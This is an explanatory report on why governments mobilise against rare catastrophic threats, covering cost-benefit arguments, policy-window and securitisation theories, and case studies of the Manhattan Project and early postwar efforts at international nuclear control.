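# What makes governments mobilise against low-probability catastrophic threats

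## Why rare catastrophes are hard for governments to act on

A low-probability catastrophic threat is a danger that people judge unlikely in any given year but that would kill or ruin very large numbers of people if it happened. Standard examples are nuclear war, a pandemic much worse than Covid-19, the impact of a large asteroid and the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments treat these threats very unevenly. Some have led to huge spending, new agencies and treaties within a few years, while others, including very large volcanic eruptions, have led to many studies but hardly any funding.

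Researchers disagree about how large the harm must be to count as catastrophic. The American judge Richard Posner, in a 2004 book, counted only threats to everyone's survival. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2005) noted in *Book Reviews* that this excluded even the 1918 influenza, which killed 20 to 40 million people. McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026), in *High impact low probability events*, use a definition with no minimum death toll, under which the size of a shock is relative to the place it hits. The looser definition suits a study of governments better, because officials have often acted on dangers well short of extinction.

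### Measuring mobilisation

Mobilisation here means a rapid, large commitment of money, staff, law or new institutions to one threat, measured against what the government did before. Speed is the time from when officials began to take the threat seriously to the first large decision. Money is best measured as a share of public spending, because cash sums from 1942 and 2026 are not comparable and a share shows what the government gave up. A new law counts if it is binding, which excludes declarations of concern. A new institution counts if it has its own staff, budget and mandate.

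These measures can give different results, mainly because governments respond to a danger in two ways. They can build a capability, such as a weapon, a vaccine stockpile or a network of telescopes, or they can impose restraint, meaning limits on the dangerous activity itself. Restraint may require almost no public spending while heavily burdening an industry or an army, so spending figures understate it. Durability, the extent to which funding, staff and legal duties survive after attention has faded, is a separate matter, because a government can mobilise very well and have little of this left five years later.

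### Expected loss

The usual way to compare a rare danger with a common one is by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. In an imaginary country of 50 million people, road accidents kill 2,000 people every year, and a new pathogen has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 5 million. The expected loss from the pathogen is 5,000 deaths a year, two and a half times the toll on the roads, so on this measure it deserves more attention. But a minister who serves four years and ignores the pathogen has a 99.6 per cent chance of leaving office before such an outbreak, while road deaths will be in the newspapers every week.

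In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ran this kind of calculation for the United States. They used the cost-benefit method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules, and their case does not depend on giving weight to future generations.

Shulman and Thornley start from estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord published in and around 2020 for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) from AI, a 3 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent, which is 1.85 per cent per decade if spread evenly over the century. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion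 people, and they expect world population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so an American's chance of dying in such an event within the decade is at least five-ninths of 1.85 per cent. After allowing for people who die of something else first, they arrive at about 1 per cent, which they say is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

The package includes prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, arms-control measures, and research on AI safety and governance. The items add up to $319.6 billion over ten years, rounded up to "less than $400 billion". Nearly all of the money is for biology, and only about 3 per cent is for AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk.

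To estimate the benefit, Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Agencies convert lives into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which they calculate by finding out what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death and scaling it up to one whole life. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount that sum at 7 per cent a year, as if all the costs fell today and all the benefit arrived in ten years, and get $646 billion. They consider these inputs far too cautious and also give the result for inputs they find more reasonable.

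| | Cautious inputs | Preferred inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the decade's risk | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by a cost of $400 billion | 1.6 | about 20 |

The weakest input is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it with a thought experiment, arguing that in a huge set of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it does amount to removing only about a twentieth of the risk they estimate. But if the true risk were a tenth of their estimate and the package still removed the same fraction of it, the cautious case would return only about $65 billion on $400 billion, while the preferred case would still return twice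 its cost. The conclusion therefore survives a large error in the risk estimate only if one also accepts the more generous inputs.

A large error is quite possible, because no catastrophe of this size has ever happened and the estimates rest on expert judgement, informed by near-misses and trends. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that machine-learning researchers in one survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly, and that much of the danger from AI and engineered pandemics may lie more than a decade away. Their AI estimates date from 2020 to 2022. They also count every full-scale nuclear war as killing 5 billion people, although Shulman himself expects the resulting famine to be milder than the estimate they cite. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on how scholars study human extinction, argues that these scholars should openly state the moral and empirical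 assumptions behind such numbers. Shulman and Thornley do state theirs, so readers can change them.

A stronger version of the argument is in one of their footnotes. Pandemics about as bad as Covid-19 have occurred roughly once a century, and by one estimate Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is then worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the whole biological part of the package would cost. Most of the package's spending can therefore be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event.

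Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that policies to avert large catastrophes cannot be evaluated one at a time. Their simplest example has two disasters, each certain to halve society's consumption at a future date unless society averts it. If only one existed, society would give up as much as 33 per cent of its consumption to avert it. If the second also existed and was not averted, that figure would rise to 40 per cent, because people feel a further loss more when they are already poorer. But society would give up only 60 per cent to avert both, rather than 80 per cent, because each further sacrifice is harder for people who have already given up much of their income.

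If averting each disaster costs 35 per cent of consumption, both projects pass the test when judged separately, because each is worth 40 per cent. But averting only one is better than averting both. On Martin and Pindyck's measure of welfare, where higher is better, averting neither scores −5, averting both −4.73 and averting exactly one −4.62. Once society has paid to avert one disaster, averting the second is worth 33 per cent of remaining consumption but still costs 35 per cent. Choosing the best project first and then working down the list can also fail. In another of their examples, with three disasters, the best single project is not part of the best set.

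They also applied the method to seven real threats, using numbers they describe as rough. At a moderate aversion to risk, society should avert five of the seven, leaving out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. At a higher aversion, it should avert the climate catastrophe too, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Because the choice of threats changes with the level of risk aversion, the method doesn't give a finance ministry a single ranking to work from.

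Martin and Pindyck explain that the objection has little force when projects are few and small relative to the economy, because the ordinary rule then holds. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year, well under 1 per cent of American output, so the objection largely doesn't apply to it, though it does apply to larger proposals. In a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh cited work by the economist Charles Jones on spending to reduce the risk from AI. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1 per cent of GDP on this every year is justified even for people who care nothing about future generations, and in the baseline version more than 8 per cent is justified. A government that spent 8 per cent of GDP on one threat would have to consider what it could still afford to do about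 the others.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Even the cautious calculations suggest that governments spend too little, and the one for pandemics does so without unusual assumptions. Wiener calls this problem the tragedy of the uncommons, a play on the tragedy of the commons, in which each user takes a little too much from a shared pasture or fishery until it collapses. As a fishery declines, catches shrink and prices rise, and societies have often learnt to set limits in time. With a rare catastrophe, there may be no worsening trend to notice and no second chance.

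Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, attributed the neglect to what he called unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence. Unavailability is the lack of memorable past examples. People attend to risks that have such examples and so neglect new or very rare dangers, according to research cited in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Careful statistical analysis of past experience helps little. If a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, the probability of 75 years without one is 93 per cent; if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is 99 per cent. Seventy-five quiet years therefore provide little evidence about which of the two risks a country faces. Wiener considered this inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty itself, the best reason to take precautions in advance.

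Mass numbing means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Five billion deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than five million, and may not feel worse at all. Underdeterrence means that the prospect of punishment does too little to discourage carelessness. Courts and voters punish carelessness after the harm, but a large enough catastrophe could leave no working court, no defendant able to pay and no election at which to vote anyone out.

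People also sometimes overstate rare risks that they dread and neglect routine ones, according to research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others that Wiener cited in his 2005 review. McMillan and colleagues report errors in both directions. A plausible explanation is that people react more to how vividly they can picture a danger than to how probable it is. If so, governments will sometimes do too much. Precautions can also create new dangers. In one of Wiener's examples, an attempt to deflect an asteroid breaks it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth than the original.

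Institutional incentives add to the neglect. The Australian Treasury lecture explains that protection from a global catastrophe benefits every country, whether or not it paid, so each has a reason to let others pay. It also notes that the future people with the most at stake cannot vote. Some studies suggest that current voters also give governments little credit for prevention.

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology, including civil servants, advisers and staff of companies and campaign groups. Several said that better systems would come only after a disaster. One senior adviser, speaking about pandemics in late 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, predicted, "Something's going to happen, and then it's going to be obvious". Another interviewee blamed lack of time more than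 incentives, and compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. The sample was small and recruited largely through personal contacts, so it cannot show how common these views are.

### Windows and emergencies

If governments normally neglect these threats, the times when they mobilise need explaining. The best-known model is one the political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) summarises it as three streams that mostly run separately: problems competing for attention, proposals that experts and officials have worked out, and politics, which covers elections, interest groups and the public mood. Occasionally the three come together and open a policy window, a short period when major change is possible. Policy entrepreneurs, people or groups with a proposal ready, use the window to present it as a solution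 to the problem then getting attention.

Early in 2001, a US government commission proposed a national agency for homeland security, but a bill to create one made no headway in Congress. After the attacks of September 11, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, merging 22 existing agencies. The attacks were a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. It mattered that the plan already existed, because attention usually moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most of the many windows of opportunity for policy change close unused.

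A focusing event does not guarantee a window for policy change. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, as finding that much depends on whether organised groups are ready, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether the public already cared. A warning shot, an event that makes a larger future danger credible without being that catastrophe, does not guarantee one either. Leigh counts SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warning shots before Covid-19, yet the world was still underprepared.

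DeLeo and colleagues cite a review of more than 300 studies which found that researchers share the terms of Kingdon's model but define them differently. This makes the model hard to use as evidence, because if the terms are loose enough, the presence or absence of a policy window can explain any outcome. The remedy is to ask questions whose answers could go either way, such as whether the proposal had been written down before the event and who was pushing for it.

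Securitisation is the successful presentation of an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars in Copenhagen developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how governments get permission to do what ordinary politics would block. It succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim. After September 11, the Bush administration presented terrorism as a threat to the nation's existence, and within about six weeks Congress passed the Patriot Act, which granted broad new surveillance powers, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate. When the thing to be protected is humanity as a whole, scholars call the process macrosecuritisation. The danger need not be as large as the speaker claims, so a government can gain emergency powers by exaggerating a threat and can also fail to persuade its audience of a real one.

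### The choice of cases

Studying only mobilisations could not show what causes them, because whatever they have in common might be just as common among threats that governments ignored. Wiener made this criticism of Jared Diamond's book *Collapse*, whose sample consisted mainly of societies that failed. The cases compared here therefore include both threats that governments acted on and threats they largely neglected. The atomic bomb, Sputnik, the ozone layer and Chernobyl all led to large or fast action. Asteroid detection grew slowly from almost nothing, while pandemic funding has surged and shrunk. Attempts at international control of nuclear and biological weapons had mixed results. Nuclear winter, large eruptions and solar storms drew research but little other action. The outcome for AI is not yet known. About a dozen cases, most centred on the United States and all chosen with some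 knowledge of their outcomes, can suggest causes and rule some out, but cannot show how often governments respond to threats of this kind.

Several of the cases also do not fit the definition well. The Sputnik satellite was already in orbit, and Americans feared Soviet missiles and falling behind, not a rare disaster in the strict sense. Ozone loss was under way when governments acted on it, and the Chernobyl reactor had already exploded. This report includes these cases because they show governments moving quickly on a danger before its worst form had arrived.

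Estimates of a threat's probability depend on when they are made. In 1942 American officials thought a German atomic bomb was a serious possibility; historians now know that Germany was nowhere near building one. Hindsight can also make a threat seem less likely than it was, because a disaster that never happened may still have been likely at the time. Explaining why a government acted requires knowing how likely its officials thought the threat was, even if they were wrong. Judging whether it was right to act requires the best estimate that the evidence at the time could support, and for some of these threats nobody had made one.

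## The Manhattan Project, 1939–1945

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The government funded it mainly because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so it responded to the threat by building a capability rather than by restraint. The response was slow at first. A warning from physicists reached President Franklin Roosevelt in October 1939, but he gave final approval to build a bomb more than three years later.

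### A 10 per cent chance

An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction. When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split in two and release energy, a process called fission. If each split also releases two or more neutrons, these can split more nuclei, and the reaction can grow fast enough to cause an explosion.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic war, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. He assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret. He tried and failed to raise £2,000 to test the elements one by one. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered uranium fission in Berlin. Szilard, by then in the United States, heard the news in January 1939 and wanted to keep any further findings from the Germans.

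Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to urge secrecy on Enrico Fermi, who had thought of the chain reaction independently. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a 10 per cent chance of dying of pneumonia.

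Rabi was reasoning from expected loss. But Fermi's figure was only for the chance of a chain reaction. The chance of a usable bomb was lower, and nobody had estimated the chance that Germany would build one. Szilard told the story about twenty years later, and he was a party to the argument. In his view, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

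They soon had better evidence. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium and, with Walter Zinn, detected the neutrons in a single afternoon on 3 March 1939. A month earlier he had written to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to propose that physicists in America, Britain and France keep any such results to themselves. Joliot's group published in March anyway. That one refusal was enough to end the ban, and the Columbia physicists published in April.

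### The letter to Roosevelt

The government first heard about the possibility of an atomic bomb in the spring of 1939, when Fermi cautiously briefed a Navy committee, but it took no action. In July Szilard asked the Navy for money and was told it had almost no way to support such research. The Army also refused, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, which puts the cost of the graphite and uranium he wanted at about $35,000.

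Szilard and his fellow physicist Eugene Wigner then went to see Albert Einstein on Long Island. They originally wanted him to warn Belgium not to sell Germany uranium from the Congo. But the economist Alexander Sachs, an informal adviser to Roosevelt, told Szilard to go straight to the White House and offered to deliver a letter himself. Szilard drafted the letter, dated 2 August 1939, and Einstein signed it. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction would probably yield large amounts of power, that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable, and that he believed the German government was supporting the research.

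Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October. The Department of Energy attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with the war in Europe. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Sachs waited until he could present the letter in person because he feared Roosevelt would overlook it. Szilard's account fits the Library's version better, since he and his friends had been about to look for another messenger. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about funding, but agreed over breakfast the next day. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), he wrote that he had convened a board to investigate. This was the Uranium Committee, under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards.

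When the committee met on 21 October, Szilard planned to ask for the government's blessing and raise the money from foundations. The Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much he needed anyway. Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with some further experiments. Adamson then told the physicists at length that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale decided wars. Wigner replied that in that case someone should perhaps take a second look at the Army's budget, and Adamson promised them the money.

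The government's first funding for uranium research arrived in the spring of 1940. Szilard later found it incredible that nobody in the United States had run a single experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and that spring. In June 1940 Briggs told a group of scientific advisers, which included Szilard and Fermi, that he would dissolve the group after that day's meeting. The concern was that if the government spent the half a million dollars or so under discussion and the chain reaction failed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad to have relied on people who were not long-standing American citizens. Columbia University got a $40,000 contract that autumn, after Roosevelt's new defence research committee had taken over the work.

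Briggs had some reason for caution. Szilard himself had written in a memorandum to him, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), that nobody could predict with any assurance whether the main experiment would work. Even so, a 10 per cent chance of a weapon that could decide the war was surely worth half a million dollars. But officials had an incentive not to spend the money, because Congress could blame them for a failed experiment and would never hear of one that had not taken place.

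### The British estimate

By early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. The push to go further came from Britain. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks that if the committee's conclusion had stood, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

Only about one part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs, and separating it from the rest is extremely difficult. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a fairly small amount of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode. Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, which completed its report on a uranium bomb in July 1941.

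The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had started with "more skepticism than belief", but it now estimated that a bomb containing 25 pounds of uranium-235 would have the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. By its estimate, a plant costing about £5 million could produce enough material for three bombs a month, and the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The physics was still untested, since nobody could try the principle on a small scale. But officials could now compare the bomb with other weapons by price and delivery date, which Einstein's letter had not allowed.

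The physicist Mark Oliphant travelled to the United States to make sure the Americans understood the findings. The findings reached Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office. On 9 October 1941, without waiting for an American review to finish, Bush told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace about the British results, the likely cost and the uncertainties. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to find out as quickly as possible whether a bomb could be built and at what price, but not to start production without further permission. Roosevelt added that he could find a way to pay for it.

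The American review, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, followed on 6 November. Compton's committee thought a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million. Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor ten days later, and on 19 January 1942 Roosevelt returned the report with a short note, in which he wrote "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe.

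By then Bush had already reorganised the work and appointed scientists to run each part of it. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942), dated 9 March, he reported that the weapon looked more powerful, and production more certain, than he had believed in October. The letter listed 26 contracts totalling $2.6 million. Two days later Roosevelt extended his authorisation and demanded "absolute secrecy". The Army formally established the Manhattan Project in August, and Roosevelt gave final approval to build a bomb in December.

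| Date | Money committed or spent | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| October 1939 | $6,000 promised | none |
| Autumn 1940 | $40,000 contract with Columbia | none |
| November 1941 | | $50–100 million, for uranium separation only |
| March 1942 | $2.6 million in listed contracts | |
| December 1942 | $85 million available | $400 million for the whole programme |
| End of 1945 | $1.89 billion spent | |

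### What it cost and who knew

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to Deborah Stine's Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). At its peak the project took about 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP, the same share of GDP as the Apollo moon programme at its peak. Stine dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* dates it to 1944. The earlier year fits Stine's percentages better, because they imply a federal budget of about 40 per cent of GDP, which the United States had in 1944 but not in 1946.

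Wellerstein (2013) calculated in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 per cent of the project's money went to the plants that made the explosive material and only 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235. Hanford in Washington state used reactors to make plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. The workforce reached about 125,000 in mid-1944. Even so, by the Brookings figures, the United States spent about three times as much on tanks as on the project.

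The early cost estimates were far too low. Oak Ridge alone cost $1.19 billion, about twelve times the highest figure that Compton's committee had given for separating uranium. The first estimate for the whole project, $148 million, was also far below the final cost. The schedule was predicted much more accurately. In Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), the project's military policy committee saw a good chance that production would begin by the middle of 1945, and the first test took place that July. Roosevelt approved a much smaller sum than the project eventually required, and the factories were under construction by the time the cost had grown, so he never had to decide whether a bomb was worth $2 billion.

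Congress did not get to decide either. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, the project's leaders thought Congress could stop the project by cutting its funding or forcing a public debate, whereas German knowledge of it probably could not. The War Department discouraged members from asking questions. In February 1944, Stine writes, congressional leaders gave the department what amounted to a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about the project. A year later Representative Albert Engel threatened to strike down the project's budget and air the rumours he had heard unless officials told him the secret. Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused, and Engel eventually gave way.

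In 1940 the prospect of a congressional inquiry helped delay half a million dollars in funding. From 1942 secrecy removed that obstacle, and the project spent thousands of times as much. The case therefore can't show whether voters or legislators would have paid for protection against a German bomb if asked. They did support the war, and the project drew on that support.

### Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union

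Physicists in all the main warring countries knew about fission in 1939. Britain was the first to produce a convincing estimate of what a bomb would require, and Prime Minister Winston Churchill approved a bomb programme within weeks of the MAUD report. But the MAUD Committee was already having trouble finding scientists, and British industry was fully occupied and within range of German bombers. By mid-1942 British officials had concluded that they could not build full-scale plants at home during the war. In 1943 Britain merged its effort into the American one.

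The Soviet Union also obtained the MAUD findings, through its spies, in the autumn of 1941, when German armies were already deep inside the country. The government restarted uranium research on a small scale about a year later, and made the bomb a top priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. It tested its first bomb four years later.

Germany began early, convening a first group of physicists in April 1939, and the Army took over the research when war broke out in September. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, put the programme's whole wartime budget at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. They found no German equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the group, devoted about half a page of a 42-page report on reactors to a nuclear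 explosive, and he described something closer to an exploding reactor than a bomb. Without a sound account of how a bomb would work, officials had no basis for deciding to build one.

The timing was also bad for a German bomb. In mid-1940, when a large programme might still have produced one, Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for a new weapon. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, an order went out to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army returned the uranium project to a civilian research council early in 1942. In June Heisenberg met a delegation from Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who was looking for new weapons. Heisenberg doubted that a bomb was feasible, and according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, Germany therefore abandoned the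 idea. Small-scale reactor research continued until 1945.

Speer backed the V-2 rocket instead, which cost about 2 billion marks. Popp and colleagues estimate that this was roughly as heavy a burden on the German economy as the Manhattan Project was on the American one. Germany was thus willing to gamble on an expensive new weapon.

Historians still disagree about whether German scientists tried to build a bomb. Mark Walker, who wrote the standard histories, holds that the answer depends on what "tried" means, since the scientists made what progress they could with limited resources. Popp and colleagues reply that nobody in the German project worked on a fast-neutron explosion in uranium-235, which a uranium bomb requires, and that the bomb programme never started, so it did not fail. Both sides agree that the German state did not mobilise the industry needed to build a bomb.

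### The letter, the estimate, the rival and the war

Wellerstein doubts that the outcome would have been very different without Einstein's letter, although popular accounts give it most of the credit and the Nuclear Museum still calls it "vital". The evidence supports him, since the government spent very little for two years after Sachs's visit, and the British work that changed its mind did not depend on the letter. The letter probably did bring forward reactor research at Columbia, which later helped the plutonium programme.

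Fear of a German bomb was just as strong in 1939, so it cannot explain the change in 1941 either. It does explain why refugee physicists kept pressing officials, and later why the work was so urgent. Officials had almost no evidence to support the fear. Bush told Roosevelt in March 1942 that they might be in a race, but that he had no indication of the enemy's progress. That December, his committee thought it "entirely possible" that Germany was six months or a year ahead, but called such comparisons "nearly pure speculation".

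That fear was reasonable in 1942. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany controlled the only large plant making heavy water, which is useful for reactors. With hindsight, Popp and colleagues rule out a German uranium bomb but think a few plutonium bombs were just conceivable if a determined programme had begun by mid-1940. By 1944 the fear was harder to justify. German physicists had published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, which suggested they had time to spare. Peierls read the German journals for the first few years and found them reassuring. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, examined a German paper that, taken at face value, implied the Germans were far behind, but he warned it might be a deception.

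The feasibility estimate fits the timing best. Bush went to Roosevelt within about three months of the MAUD report, and Roosevelt ordered fast work while the United States was still at peace. Germany never had such an estimate and never attempted a comparable project. The war then determined the scale. In October 1941 Roosevelt had authorised research and planning; after Pearl Harbor the project could draw on scarce materials, labour and almost unlimited secret funds. The war also helped produce the estimate, since Britain had set up its committee while fighting Germany. Britain and the Soviet Union both had the estimate, the enemy and the war, but lacked spare industrial capacity. On this evidence the estimate was probably necessary for the American decision, but far from enough to produce a bomb without that capacity.

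### After the German threat had gone

Germany surrendered in May 1945, and an American Army unit sent to investigate its nuclear research found no trace of even the early stages of a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued, but Szilard, who had wanted the bomb as a defence against Germany, now asked what its purpose was and tried to prevent its use on Japanese cities. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for the $2 billion spent, and asked how the government could get money for further atomic research if the project had nothing to show.

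Officials already had reasons to continue the work without a German rival. The MAUD Committee had argued in 1941 that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no country would want to be without such a weapon. Bush's committee wrote in December 1942 that if nations were going to build atomic power plants, the United States had to be one of them.

The workforce still shrank quickly. Restricted Data (2013), Wellerstein's blog on nuclear secrecy, shows more than 10,000 people leaving at the end of the war and a long decline until late 1946. By then Congress had passed a law creating a permanent civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the factories and laboratories in January 1947. The United Nations was still debating plans to put atomic energy under international control.

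## International control of nuclear and biological weapons

In 1946, the American government proposed putting all nuclear weapons factories, including its own, under an international authority. This was the first official attempt to restrain the bomb, and it failed within a year. A later attempt to restrain biological weapons led to a 1972 treaty that more than 180 countries have joined. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

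### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant, a chemist, were worried about an arms race before the first bomb was ready. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they predicted in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and argued that only an international agreement could provide security after that.

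In January 1946 the United Nations (UN) set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and the State Department needed a plan to present to it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants to draft one. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led the group, and Oppenheimer was its only nuclear physicist.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected the obvious plan of having every country promise not to build bombs and sending inspectors to check. They argued that most of the steps towards nuclear power are also steps towards a bomb, so a country could do much of the work legally and inspectors would have to guess its intentions. Inspectors would also need to know as much about the technology as the people they were inspecting, because they could not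 look for a type of factory they had never heard of. For one type of plant used to separate uranium-235, a single plant would need 300 inspectors. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would take such jobs, which offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium reactors, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. National governments and companies could do other research and run some power reactors under licence, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or mixed with material that made it hard to use in a bomb. This would make inspection much easier, because if only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium,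 any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues did not expect anyone to achieve nuclear fusion on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. Control of uranium would still have covered hydrogen bombs, because they need a fission bomb to set them off.

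The consultants recognised that some countries might break the agreement. They wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil. Early warning would give other countries time to respond, alone or together.

The plan also protected the American position during the transition. The United States would disclose its knowledge in stages, and the plan set no date for it to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee, which included Bush and Conant, estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. It seriously doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could build a bomb within five years. The Soviet Union tested one less than three and a half years after the committee made this estimate.

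### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority and most of its powers. His additions were fixed penalties for violations and a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape those penalties. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits him with adding mandatory inspection, but Barnard and colleagues had already called inspection vital.

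Baruch argued that a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its territory might need twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. This was a weakness in the consultants' scheme, because spreading plants around the world for balance also gave more countries this shortcut. Baruch concluded that punishment had to come too quickly to allow a debate.

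The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied in an address that the International Panel on Fissile Materials dates to 19 June. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned first. According to Nuremberg Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side, the Soviet Union would then have joined a control system under the Security Council, where it had a veto.

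| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | International authority does the dangerous work | The same | A ban on the weapons, with controls to follow |
| Response to violations | Other countries act on early warning | Fixed penalties, no veto | Security Council, with veto |
| When the US gives up its bombs | At an unspecified stage | Once controls are working | Before controls are working |

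The order of these steps was the hardest thing to settle. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign surveyors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without any way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. The US Army was also demobilising quickly, and OSTI's *international control*, a history published by the Department of Energy's scientific information office, explains that American officials saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe.

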